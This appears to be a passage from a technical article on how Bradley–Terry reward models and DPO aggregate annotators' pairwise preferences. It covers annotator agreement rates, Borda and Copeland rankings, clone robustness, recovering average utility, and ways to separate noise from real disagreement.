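| Start | 1.000 | 0.000 | 73.1% |
| After the first annotator chooses A | 1.027 | −0.027 | 74.2% |
| After the second annotator chooses B | 0.953 | 0.047 | 71.2% |

These steps are largest when the model confidently predicts the opposite choice, so a single dissenting label moves the scores more than one that agrees with the majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) incorrectly says that the steps are largest when the two answers have similar scores.

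If annotators keep choosing A and B equally often, the gap shrinks until the scores are equal and the pushes in each direction cancel. Two people with firm and opposite preferences therefore produce the same scores as two people who choose by tossing a coin. If 70 annotators choose A and 30 choose B, the gap settles at 0.85, where 70 pushes of 0.3 balance 30 pushes of 0.7.

This example treats the two scores as free parameters. In a real reward model, a training step changes the weights θ, which changes the scores of many other answers too.

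### How often the first annotators agreed

Three papers brought the method to language models, and each reported how often people chose the same answer. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They defined a good summary as one they judged good themselves, and hired annotators because they could not make all the comparisons on their own. By that definition, an annotator who disagreed with the researchers was wrong. The researchers trained the annotators, kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the worst performers.

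OpenAI then trained InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, selected partly for agreement with the researchers. They also recruited a second group without a screening test, to check whether the results held for people who had produced none of the training data.

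In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) mostly let annotators decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, hoping to benefit from varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd". They selected annotators for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement.

| Study | Whose choices | Agreement |
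|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators and researchers | 77% |
| | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| | Annotators with one another | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened annotators with one another | 72.6% |
| | Unscreened annotators with one another | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Annotators and researchers | about 63% |

The 63% is not comparable with the rates between annotators, and the tasks also differed, so the table cannot show that Anthropic's annotators were less careful. An agreement rate of 72% also does not mean that 28% of the answers were wrong. Two people agree 72% of the time if everyone has the same favourite in each pair and picks it 83% of the time. They agree just as often if everyone has a settled view and each pair divides people 83 to 17.

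Stiennon and colleagues attributed much of the noise to comparisons that were "quite difficult and subjective". Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they had discussed the cases. Discussion may have exposed oversights or led people to adopt a common standard. The written instructions left room for different standards, because they listed six qualities of a good summary, including accuracy and brevity, but gave no strict rule for trading them off.

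The researchers usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Where they collected three, the majority's choice matched the researchers' 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator. This increase does not show that voting averaged away mistakes. In the simple example above, the rate would rise from 72% to 78% whether people wavered or had settled differences, because a majority of three is more likely than one person to hold the more common view. Removing the annotators who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model, and neither did removing low-confidence labels.

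Ouyang and colleagues also relied on one contractor for most comparisons, because of the cost. Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, which means it fit the training examples too closely to predict new ones well. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. The pairs are still not independent, although the formula assumes they are, because a person who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

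To test whether the annotators had similar preferences, Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of people in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of people in the group left out. This small drop is good evidence that contractors who had received the same instructions shared standards, but not that the people who would use the chatbot shared them too. The researchers made a similar point, and warned that "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable" when annotators disagree. If a text mainly affects a minority group, for example, developers might want to give more weight to annotators from that group.

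Bai and colleagues let annotators indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but used this only to discard the weakest preferences, and counted all other comparisons equally. For helpfulness, the gap between the reward model's scores for two answers predicted very accurately how often annotators would choose the higher-scoring one, though this does not explain why a minority chose the other. Bai and colleagues then used the score directly as the reward in further training, although a score that predicts choices need not be the best thing to maximise. They wrote that there was "no good reason" to do this except that earlier work had, and suggested that penalising bad answers more heavily might be better.

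### One judgement for each pair

Bradley and Terry's tasters compared the same three roasts repeatedly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the data for reward models are very different. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, the Bradley-Terry formula estimated scores for 130 models from 1.7 million comparisons. A typical reward-model dataset contains half as many comparisons as answers, because each answer appears only once. If every answer had its own separately fitted score, the winner of each pair would score infinitely higher than the loser, and an answer outside the dataset would have no score.

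A reward model avoids this by calculating scores from features that many answers share. Statisticians had done the same for sports teams since the 1970s, predicting a new team's strength from characteristics such as its line-up. In a reward model, the network learns the features from text, and its last layer combines them into a score. Because answers share features, an annotator's choice between two recipes can affect the score of a travel itinerary.

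Disagreement is harder to see when only one annotator judges each pair. Suppose 100 annotators each judge a different pair, in which one answer is long, the other is short and both are equally good otherwise. Seventy annotators always prefer long answers and 30 always prefer short ones, but no pair has conflicting labels because each has only one. If length is the only feature the network can use, it learns to score long answers 0.85 higher and predicts that the long answer will get 70% of the vote in every new pair. A 70/30 vote on a single pair would produce the same gap, even though each annotator here is completely consistent.

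The network can do better only if something in the prompt reveals who is judging. If people who like short answers ask more questions about programming, the network can learn to give higher scores to short answers to those questions. Bai and colleagues' annotators wrote their own messages, which might contain such clues. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to customers' prompts, which would reveal much less about the contractors. A large network could also memorise each pair's label over repeated passes through the data, so developers usually make only one pass.

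Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained this way approaches the true reward, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that a true reward exists, and that each annotator adds a personal "bias" to the true value of each answer and then always chooses the answer with the higher total. The randomness comes from drawing an annotator from the population, as in McFadden's model of commuters, though McFadden called the personal differences taste rather than bias. They also assume that the biases are independent from one comparison to the next, which rules out an annotator who always prefers short answers.

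### Training without a separate reward model

After fitting a reward model, developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting version. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to combine the two stages, known as DPO. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting version gives answer y to prompt x, and let π(y|x) be the same probability after training. Let λ be the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is then

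π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Calculating Z(x) is impractical because there are so many possible answers. But we can turn the equation around to express the reward in terms of the chatbot:

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).

Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives

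L = −log σ(λ log(π(y_c|x)/π₀(y_c|x)) − λ log(π(y_r|x)/π₀(y_r|x))).

Developers can minimise this by adjusting the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In this method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), the chatbot's own probabilities define the scores. Rafailov and colleagues note that DPO still fits a Bradley–Terry model. It therefore explains everyone's choices by one utility plus noise. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO avoids relying on a reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers but still converts comparisons between answers into a separate score for each.

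A modest majority can have a large effect on the chatbot. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B, λ is 0.1 and the starting version gives the two answers equally often. An exact fit requires a reward gap of 0.847, and dividing that by λ gives 8.47. After training, the chatbot therefore gives A e^8.47, or about 4,800, times as often as B. Training with a separate reward model and the same penalty would give the same result.

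### How widely developers still use it

The Bradley–Terry formula remains the usual starting point for learning from preferences. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert describes the Bradley–Terry reward model as the most common kind, and he reports in a later revision that most preference training for language models uses it. Raheja and Pochhi compare seven training methods and classify four of them, including DPO, as using Bradley–Terry. Researchers have also extended the formula to new tasks. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted version to score coding agents' attempts at the same task. When there are eight attempts, it fits this version to 20 of the 28 possible comparisons.

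But preference training is now a smaller part of training as a whole. Two of InstructGPT's three training stages involved fitting or using the reward model. According to Lambert, DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly on reasoning problems whose answers a program could check, and used preference reward models only in a final stage. By 2026 several developers were training specialised versions of a model and then combining their skills in a single model. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have not published their full methods, so outsiders don't know exactly how much they rely on the formula. Developers no longer need people's preferences where a program can check the answer, so the questions left for annotators are more likely to be ones on which they can disagree without being wrong.

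Recent textbooks acknowledge that the formula is a simplification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the formula's assumptions, which it says real data often violate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops a more general model that reduces to Bradley–Terry under certain assumptions.

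### Flipped labels and unreliable annotators

Some methods keep the single utility and add a model of annotator error. Their developers have good reason to expect errors. Bai and colleagues told annotators that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the annotators often preferred answers with web links that did not work. An annotator who wanted a working link and chose a broken one made a mistake. Stiennon and colleagues found that people agree less on harder comparisons, which is also what one would expect if people sometimes misjudge close cases.

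One approach assumes that a fixed share ε of labels are flipped, so that the dataset records the opposite of what the annotator would have chosen under the formula. If Δ is the score of A minus the score of B, then

P(the label favours A) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)).

Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers, which is equivalent to allowing for flipped labels. Half of random answers are the opposite of the intended answer, so 10% random answers have the same effect as 5% flipped labels. Developers can make the same allowance in the DPO loss.

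Allowing for flipped labels makes the scores less sensitive to careless answers. If A already scores 4 points more than B, a label favouring B would normally push the scores together with a strength of 0.98. When the training objective allows for 5% of labels being flipped, the strength is only 0.24, because the label is then more likely to be a mistake than a real preference for B.

The other approach multiplies the gap between the true utilities by the annotators' reliability number, β. Sun and colleagues use a single β for all annotators to calculate how many labels will correctly favour the answer with the higher true utility. In one example, where annotators compare two answers from the same chatbot, about 67% of labels are correct. The share rises to 84% if annotators are about three times as reliable, or if the answers' utilities are spread about three times as widely. Sun and colleagues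 therefore recommend asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts, which usually differ more in quality. That should help annotators who struggle to choose between answers of similar quality, but it would not change the preferences of someone who consistently wants something else from an answer.

When a minority has settled preferences, assuming that some labels are flipped widens the reward gap in the majority's favour. A 70/30 vote normally produces a gap of 0.85, and a 90/10 vote a gap of 2.20. If the developer assumes that 5% of labels are flipped, the gaps grow to 0.96 and 2.83, because the developer is treating part of the minority's vote as mistakes.

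## What does a fitted reward measure when people want different things?

More data brings the fitted scores closer to the utilities behind annotators' choices if the annotators share the same values. When they want different things, the Bradley–Terry fit still gives every answer a score, but there are no common utilities for the scores to approach. With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the scores rank the answers by Borda score, which is the share of people who prefer an answer to a given rival, averaged over all its rivals.

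Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this way of ranking candidates in eighteenth-century France. In his version, each voter ranks the candidates, a candidate earns one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower, and the candidate with the most points wins. Ranking candidates by points gives the same order as ranking them by average share.

### Why the fit ranks answers by Borda score

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers A > B > C and the other 45% rank them B > C > A. Each person's choices always follow their ranking.

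| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

The fitted scores imply that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do. More data would not correct this, because these are already the scores that unlimited data would give.

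To prove the general result, let q(A,k) be the share of people who prefer A to option k, and assume that annotators compare every pair equally often. At the best fit, each option's observed wins equal its expected wins, so

Σ q(A,k) = Σ σ(v(A) − v(k)),

where both sums run over all of A's rivals. The left side is A's Borda score multiplied by the number of rivals. We cannot yet compare A with B, because A's sum leaves out A and B's sum leaves out B. We therefore add to each side a tie between the option and itself, which is worth σ(0) = 1/2. The right side is now f(v(A)), where

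f(t) = Σ σ(t − v(k))

and the sum runs over all the options. With n options, this gives

(n − 1) × Borda(A) + 1/2 = f(v(A)).

The function f is the same for every option and always rises with t, so A has a higher Borda score than B exactly when v(A) is higher than v(B).

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this proof to Zermelo and credit Lowell Anderson and three co-authors with stating the ranking result in nearly its present form in 2009. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated the result for reward models with "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a judgement but is never given to the reward model as input, such as the annotator's identity, the day or a momentary lapse of attention. The proof uses only the shares q, so it holds regardless of why people chose differently.

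The reason the judgments differ affects what else the ranking means. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a case in which each option's utility differs from its average by a random amount. If these amounts are independent and have the same distribution for every option, the Borda order is also the order of average utility. Small lapses of attention may roughly meet these conditions, but differences in taste, such as a dislike of long answers, usually break both.

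Real reward models calculate scores from shared features, so they follow the Borda order only approximately and can even contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose everyone ranks a 200-word answer first, a 220-word answer second and a 10-word answer last. If the score is a fixed multiple of length, the best fit gives longer answers higher scores, because that gets two of the three comparisons right. The 220-word answer then scores higher than the 200-word answer, even though everyone prefers the 200-word answer. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that this can happen with many loss functions and with more complex reward models.

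### How the choice of rivals affects the ranking

If we remove C from the example, A takes the lead, because 55% of people prefer it to B. C is nobody's first choice, but its presence helps B, since everyone prefers B to C and only 55% prefer A to C.

C can have this effect without being common. Suppose developers draw both answers in each comparison at random from a pool. Each rival then counts towards an answer's Borda score in proportion to its share of the pool, and the same proof applies. In the example, B leads whenever C makes up more than 10% of the pool.

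Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give a case in which raising a third answer's share of the answer pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also tested 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, estimating each group's utilities from how often its members gave each response. Changing the pool could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136. The effect therefore does not depend on invented utilities. However, the respondents never compared the options in pairs, so the figures depend on the formula used to turn their responses into utilities.

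Near-duplicate answers change the pool in this way, and how many reach the dataset depends on how developers sample and filter. Suppose the pool contains ten wordings of A, ten of B and one of C, and people are indifferent between wordings of the same answer. A ranks first, but adding two more wordings of C moves B into first place, even though nobody's preferences have changed and C still ranks last.

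Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit is not robust to adding near-duplicate answers. By their definition, a robust fit gives a near-duplicate almost the same score as the original and leaves all other scores almost unchanged. To achieve this, they weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. Three wordings of C would then share roughly the weight that one had alone.

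The weighted fit is robust as long as similar answers win similar shares of the vote. Developers still have to decide what counts as similar. Two sets of medical instructions, for example, may differ only in one digit of the dose. The weighting also leaves open how much C should count in total, which determines the choice between A and B.

### Majority labels and cycles

Before fitting the reward model, many developers reduce several people's judgements of a pair to one label, the majority's choice. In the example, A would then win every comparison with B and C and receive the highest score. (Because A never loses, its score would be finite only if developers penalised large scores.) The proof above still applies with every share q replaced by 1 or 0, so the fit now ranks answers by how many rivals each beats by majority, which voting theorists call Copeland's rule.

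With the same people and the same preferences, B therefore comes first if developers keep every vote, and A comes first if they keep only the majority's. An option that beats every rival by majority is called a Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule always ranks it first, but Borda's rule may not. However, Copeland's rule treats a 51% majority like a unanimous one, and someone who is always in the minority has no effect on the scores.

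Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose a third of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Each answer has a Borda score of 0.5 and wins one majority contest, so the fitted scores are all equal with either kind of label.

The scores would also be equal if everyone were indifferent between the three answers. Indifferent people lose nothing whichever answer a chatbot gives, but in the cycle every answer is the last choice of a third of the population. The pairwise percentages differ between the two populations, at 67% in the cycle and 50% under indifference. No set of scores can reproduce the cycle's percentages, because A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A.

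*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* shows how a reward model's features affect such conflicts. A model whose features cannot distinguish A from C must give both the same score, which causes part of its error. Richer features allow different scores for A and C, but they do not remove the conflict between people, so the model still cannot fit the cycle. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, richer features reduced the error from failing to distinguish options and increased the error from incompatible preferences. The best possible fit cannot get worse overall, because a model could always leave the extra features unused.

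Halpern and colleagues describe another approach, maximal lotteries, which doesn't use scores. The chatbot gives each answer with a certain probability, and developers choose the probabilities so that a randomly drawn answer wins at least half the time against a draw from any other lottery. In the cycle, the chatbot would give each answer a third of the time. In the earlier example, it would always give A, because A beats both other answers, so 45% of people would always get their last choice.

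### How strongly people care

The vote and average utility can disagree, as in the population that Aouad and colleagues constructed. Suppose 60% of people favour A by 2 units of utility and 40% favour B by 4. With logistic noise, the share of comparisons that A wins is

0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−4) = 0.536,

so A's fitted score is 0.14 higher than B's. But the average difference in utility is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which favours B. The minority already choose B 98% of the time, so a stronger preference would hardly show in their choices. Even if they favoured B by 40 units, A would still win 52.8% of comparisons.

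No other method could do better with the same data, because A would also win 53.6% of comparisons if everyone favoured A by 0.14, and A's average utility would then be higher than B's. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when people choose without noise, no method can always rank options correctly by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues extended the proof to Bradley–Terry noise, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any noise that makes choice probabilities change smoothly with utility.

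Borda scores give every person's ranking the same weight. Without noise, an answer's Borda score is the average, over people, of the share of rivals that each person ranks below it. A person's first choice therefore adds the same amount to its score whether they would gain a little or a lot from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for their studies. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but could cost poorer students a great deal. But the researchers also warn that a system catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

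Even when majorities and average utility agree on every pair, the Borda order can differ. In another of their examples, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average utility, 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and 60% of people prefer it to each rival. But 90% prefer B to C, which gives B a Borda score of 0.65 against A's 0.60.

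The noise in people's choices sets the unit of utility, so a minority that favours B by 4 units may care more than the majority or may just choose more carefully. Averaging utilities estimated from choices therefore gives careful people extra weight, unless there is another way to put everyone on a common scale.

Halpern and colleagues collect results on how far the Borda winner's average utility can fall below that of the best answer. The results assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the logistic formula multiplies each utility gap by a number η, so a larger η makes choices more consistent. In the worst case, when η is large, the best answer has at least about η times the Borda winner's average utility. Maximal lotteries achieve a ratio of about η/2, and no method that uses only one comparison per person can guarantee a lower one.

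The guarantee gets worse as annotators become more consistent, because variation in a person's choices shows how much they care. In this model, someone who picks A 60% of the time cares less about the choice than someone who picks it 95% of the time. If everyone always picks their favourite, the choices reveal only the order of their preferences.

### Is the Borda winner a good compromise?

In the 55/45 example, B is arguably the fairer choice because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring answers with broad support over those with a narrow majority, and call its winner the response that no subgroup strongly objects to.

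That description assumes that second place means people find an answer acceptable. The same rankings could come from either of these populations:

| | Utilities for the 55% | Utilities for the 45% | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a good compromise | A 10, B 9, C 0 | B 10, C 5, A 0 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| B is a poor compromise | A 10, B 1, C 0 | B 10, C 9, A 8 | 9.1 | 5.1 |

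In the second population, most people think B is nearly as bad as C, and the rest would be almost as happy with A. The Borda scores are the same in both populations.

Critics also object that Borda's rule rewards bland options. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equal groups. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda score, although their average utility is lower than that of long or short summaries, which are tied. With the logistic noise in the example, however, medium summaries win only 50.3% of comparisons with either rival, and their fitted score is only about 0.013 higher. If a chatbot started out giving all three equally often, training with a penalty strength of 0.1 would make medium summaries only about 14% more frequent than each of the others. If people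 chose without noise, medium summaries would win two-thirds of comparisons and the effect would be much larger.

Borda's rule can also give people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the 55/45 example, the 55% could pretend to prefer C to B. B's Borda score would fall from 0.725 to 0.45, and their favourite, A, would win with 0.55. A paid annotator who sees a few unrelated pairs has little chance to do this. The risk is more realistic when a chatbot learns from its users' feedback and some of them coordinate.

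Combining judgements can also produce a poor compromise when developers have asked annotators for different things. In some comparisons in Anthropic's dataset, annotators chose the more helpful answer, and in others they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer.

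| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, low end of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses their alternative, distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of utilities for each answer. One version gives each answer its own mean and spread, using the same formula as Thurstone's Case III. The model in the table estimates a probability for each of several utility levels. Estimating a range did not help by itself, since this model still scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time when the researchers did not use the low end. The improvement came from scoring each answer near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that are helpful by one standard and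 harmful by the other. The same penalty would apply to a joke that half the annotators love and half dislike, even though their disagreement doesn't indicate danger.

### When average utility can be recovered

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single chatbot for a varied population should maximise average utility. People's choices leave the zero points of their utility scales arbitrary. Moving one person's zero point could change which answer wins under a rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person or the product of everyone's utilities, but it cannot change how answers rank by average utility. This is a good argument against those two rules when choices are the only evidence, but it does not show that one person's unit of utility equals another's. The researchers call the choice of rule a social and policy question.

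Anonymous comparisons cannot reveal average utility, but two judgements from each person let developers estimate how much utilities vary between people. In the 60/40 example, a randomly chosen person would choose A twice 46.6% of the time, compared with 28.7% if everyone favoured A by 0.14. Shirali and colleagues use the estimated variance to correct DPO. In a small simulation, the correction moved the chatbot's most likely answers towards those with the highest average utility. But when there are only two options, variance alone cannot make the average utility and the majority vote favour different ones. That happens only when the strong preferences lie mainly on one side, as in the 60/40 example, and the correction does not measure this.

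Exact recovery is possible if developers know which types of people exist and ask one person of each type about every pair. The method uses only the pairs on which all of them agree. With Bradley–Terry noise, the odds that one person chooses A are the exponential of that person's utility gap. Multiplying the odds for everyone on the panel adds up the gaps, so

log(P(all choose A) / P(all choose B)) = the sum of the panel's utility gaps.

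Dividing the logarithm by the number of people gives the average. In the 60/40 example, a panel of five would have three people who favour A by 2 and two who favour B by 4. The logarithm is 3 × 2 − 2 × 4 = −2, and dividing by five gives the correct average of −0.4.

This panel would agree on only about one in 540 comparisons, and the developers would have to discard the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable if there are more than three types and the method trains the chatbot directly, as DPO does. Developers could instead train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the data but requires more training and storage.

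One test of the unanimous-panel method used real chatbot conversations and three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as their average utility, and the unanimous-panel method raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which real people may not.

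The estimate of −0.4 depends heavily on that formula, because the panel can agree only when someone chooses against their own usual preference. If everyone answered at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the minority would choose A 6.6% of the time instead of 1.8%, and the estimated average would rise from −0.4 to −0.05. At 20%, the method would put A ahead, although nobody's utilities had changed.

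## Can comparison data show whether disagreement is noise?

Whether a developer should average out the disagreement in a 70/30 vote or preserve it depends on why people voted as they did. Anonymous forced choices can't fully determine this, and Saravanan and colleagues worked out exactly how much they leave undetermined. In their model, each annotator prefers A, prefers B or has no strict preference on any given occasion, each with a fixed probability. Having no strict preference may mean finding the answers equally good, being unable to compare them or not wanting to choose. An annotator with no strict preference who has to choose anyway picks A or B with equal probability.

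Three numbers summarise how a population responds to the pair. Let mᵢ be annotator i's probability of preferring A minus their probability of preferring B, which ranges from −1 to 1. The average preference, μ, is the mean of mᵢ across all annotators, and persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of mᵢ across them. The share with no strict preference, α, is the average probability that an annotator strictly prefers neither.

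Coin tosses split evenly, so A's share of a forced vote is (1 + μ)/2. The vote therefore fixes μ. According to the theorem, τ and α can still take any non-negative values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

For a 70/30 vote, μ is 0.4, so α can be as high as 0.6. At that maximum, 40 people in 100 might prefer A and none prefer B, while the other 60 toss coins and add 30 votes to each side. If α is zero, τ can range from 0, when everyone picks A 70% of the time, to 0.84, when 70 people in 100 always pick A and the other 30 always pick B.

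A 50–50 vote leaves the most room. It fits all three of these populations:

| Population | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | Decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A half the time and B half the time | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody ever has a strict preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

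Saravanan and colleagues suggest a different response to each: averaging out the noise, personalising the chatbot, or asking further questions. Collecting more forced choices would not help a developer decide which response to use. For any two populations that produce the same votes, a test based on those votes alone is wrong about at least one of them at least half the time. The last two columns of the table show what other data could distinguish them.

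### Asking the same person again

Let pᵢ be the probability that person i picks A when forced to choose, and let p̄ be its average over people. Two different people disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). One person asked twice gives two different answers with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), if the two answers are independent. Averaging this over people and subtracting it from the first rate leaves

2 × (the average of pᵢ² − p̄²),

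which is twice the variance of pᵢ. Since pᵢ = (1 + mᵢ)/2, that variance is τ/4, and so

disagreement between people − people's disagreement with themselves = τ/2.

Suppose two different people disagree 40% of the time, and one person asked the same question twice changes their answer 15% of the time. Then τ is 2 × (0.40 − 0.15), or 0.5. If nobody ever changed their answer, τ would be 0.8, so five-eighths of the disagreement between people is persistent. The repeated questions also limit α. People with no preference contradict themselves half the time, so a rate of 15% means that at most 30% of responses come from coin tosses.

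If the developer knows the overall vote on a pair, about 200 repeats are enough to estimate this τ to within 0.1. Few developers would collect that many for every pair, but the identity also holds for averages over many pairs. A developer could therefore have the original annotator judge each pair again and one extra person judge it once. That would show how much of the disagreement in the dataset is persistent, but not which pairs it affects.

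The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know their probabilities. Memory would break this assumption. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, so that without memory people would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, 40% of the time. If they remember and repeat their first answer five-eighths of the time, the observed rate of self-contradiction falls to 15%. The identity then gives 0.5 again, although the true value is zero.

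Waiting a few days before asking again makes people less likely to remember their first choice, and makes a passing mood less likely to affect both choices. Someone who is impatient all afternoon will favour short answers in both rounds if both take place that afternoon. But over several months people may change their minds, which the identity would count as wavering. "Persistent" therefore means lasting at least as long as the gap between the two questions.

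The layout of the form can also make indifference look like a preference. An annotator with no preference may always pick the answer on the left, so if A is on the left both times, they will seem to consistently prefer A. Randomising the order separately on each occasion makes their choice between A and B random.

Developers can avoid the memory problem by asking each person many different questions. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as relevance and style. Developers can then infer that person's weights from sufficiently varied comparisons. But each person must judge at least as many pairs as there are features, which is feasible for five features but not for the thousands that a large reward model may use.

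Even a correct estimate of τ does not show that people have different values. Saravanan and colleagues point out that τ also includes lasting differences in how people interpret the task or which standards they apply. For example, an annotator who misread the instructions and never noticed would add to τ.

### Declining to choose and choosing among three

Developers can measure α directly by allowing annotators to decline to choose. Suppose 55 people in 100 choose A, 15 choose B and 30 decline. If the 30 had been forced to choose and had split evenly, the vote would have been 70/30, hiding that only 15 people preferred B. The developer still does not learn whether those 15 would choose B again.

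In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, repeated comparisons alone did not reliably distinguish noisy populations from indifferent ones, and abstentions alone did not reliably distinguish noisy populations from split ones. Using both reliably identified all three. Abstentions by real annotators may be harder to interpret, since some will abstain to save effort, and a single button does not separate a tie from a refusal. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each option, which affects the fitted scores in the same way as two people with opposite preferences.

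Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking people to choose among three answers instead of two. They begin with a population in which half the people have taste weights β and the other half have the opposite weights, −β. Every pair of answers then splits 50–50, however different the answers are, as it would if nobody cared about any of the features.

The problem also arises when the split is uneven. Suppose answers are long, medium or short, and choices have logistic noise. People who want long answers gain 2 units of utility from each step up in length, and people who want short answers lose 2. In one population, 70% want long answers and 30% want short ones. In another, 40% want long answers and 60% don't mind.

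| | 70% want long, 30% want short | 40% want long, 60% don't mind |
|---|---|---|
| Long preferred to medium | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Medium preferred to short | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Long preferred to short | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| First choice of three: long | 61.2% | 54.7% |
| First choice of three: medium | 11.7% | 24.7% |
| First choice of three: short | 27.1% | 20.6% |

A developer can learn whether anyone wants short answers from choices among all three lengths, but not from pairwise percentages. People who want short answers rarely pick medium ones, while people with no preference pick them a third of the time.

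Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from economics that generalises this. If each person chooses once from at least three options, unlimited data determine the whole distribution of taste weights. This holds only if the features vary enough, extreme weights are rare enough, the answers people see do not depend on their tastes, and the noise is exactly Gumbel.

They tested the idea on simulated users who each made one choice and had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. The training method alternated between estimating each user's personality and retraining a separate model for each personality. For the two opposite personalities, models trained on choices among three phrases correctly predicted 58.4% of preferences for each, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% for models trained on pairs. Models trained on plenty of data with the personalities known reached 76.0%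 and 77.3%. Adding a third option therefore improved accuracy, but with only one choice per user, most of the gap to the models trained with known personalities remained.

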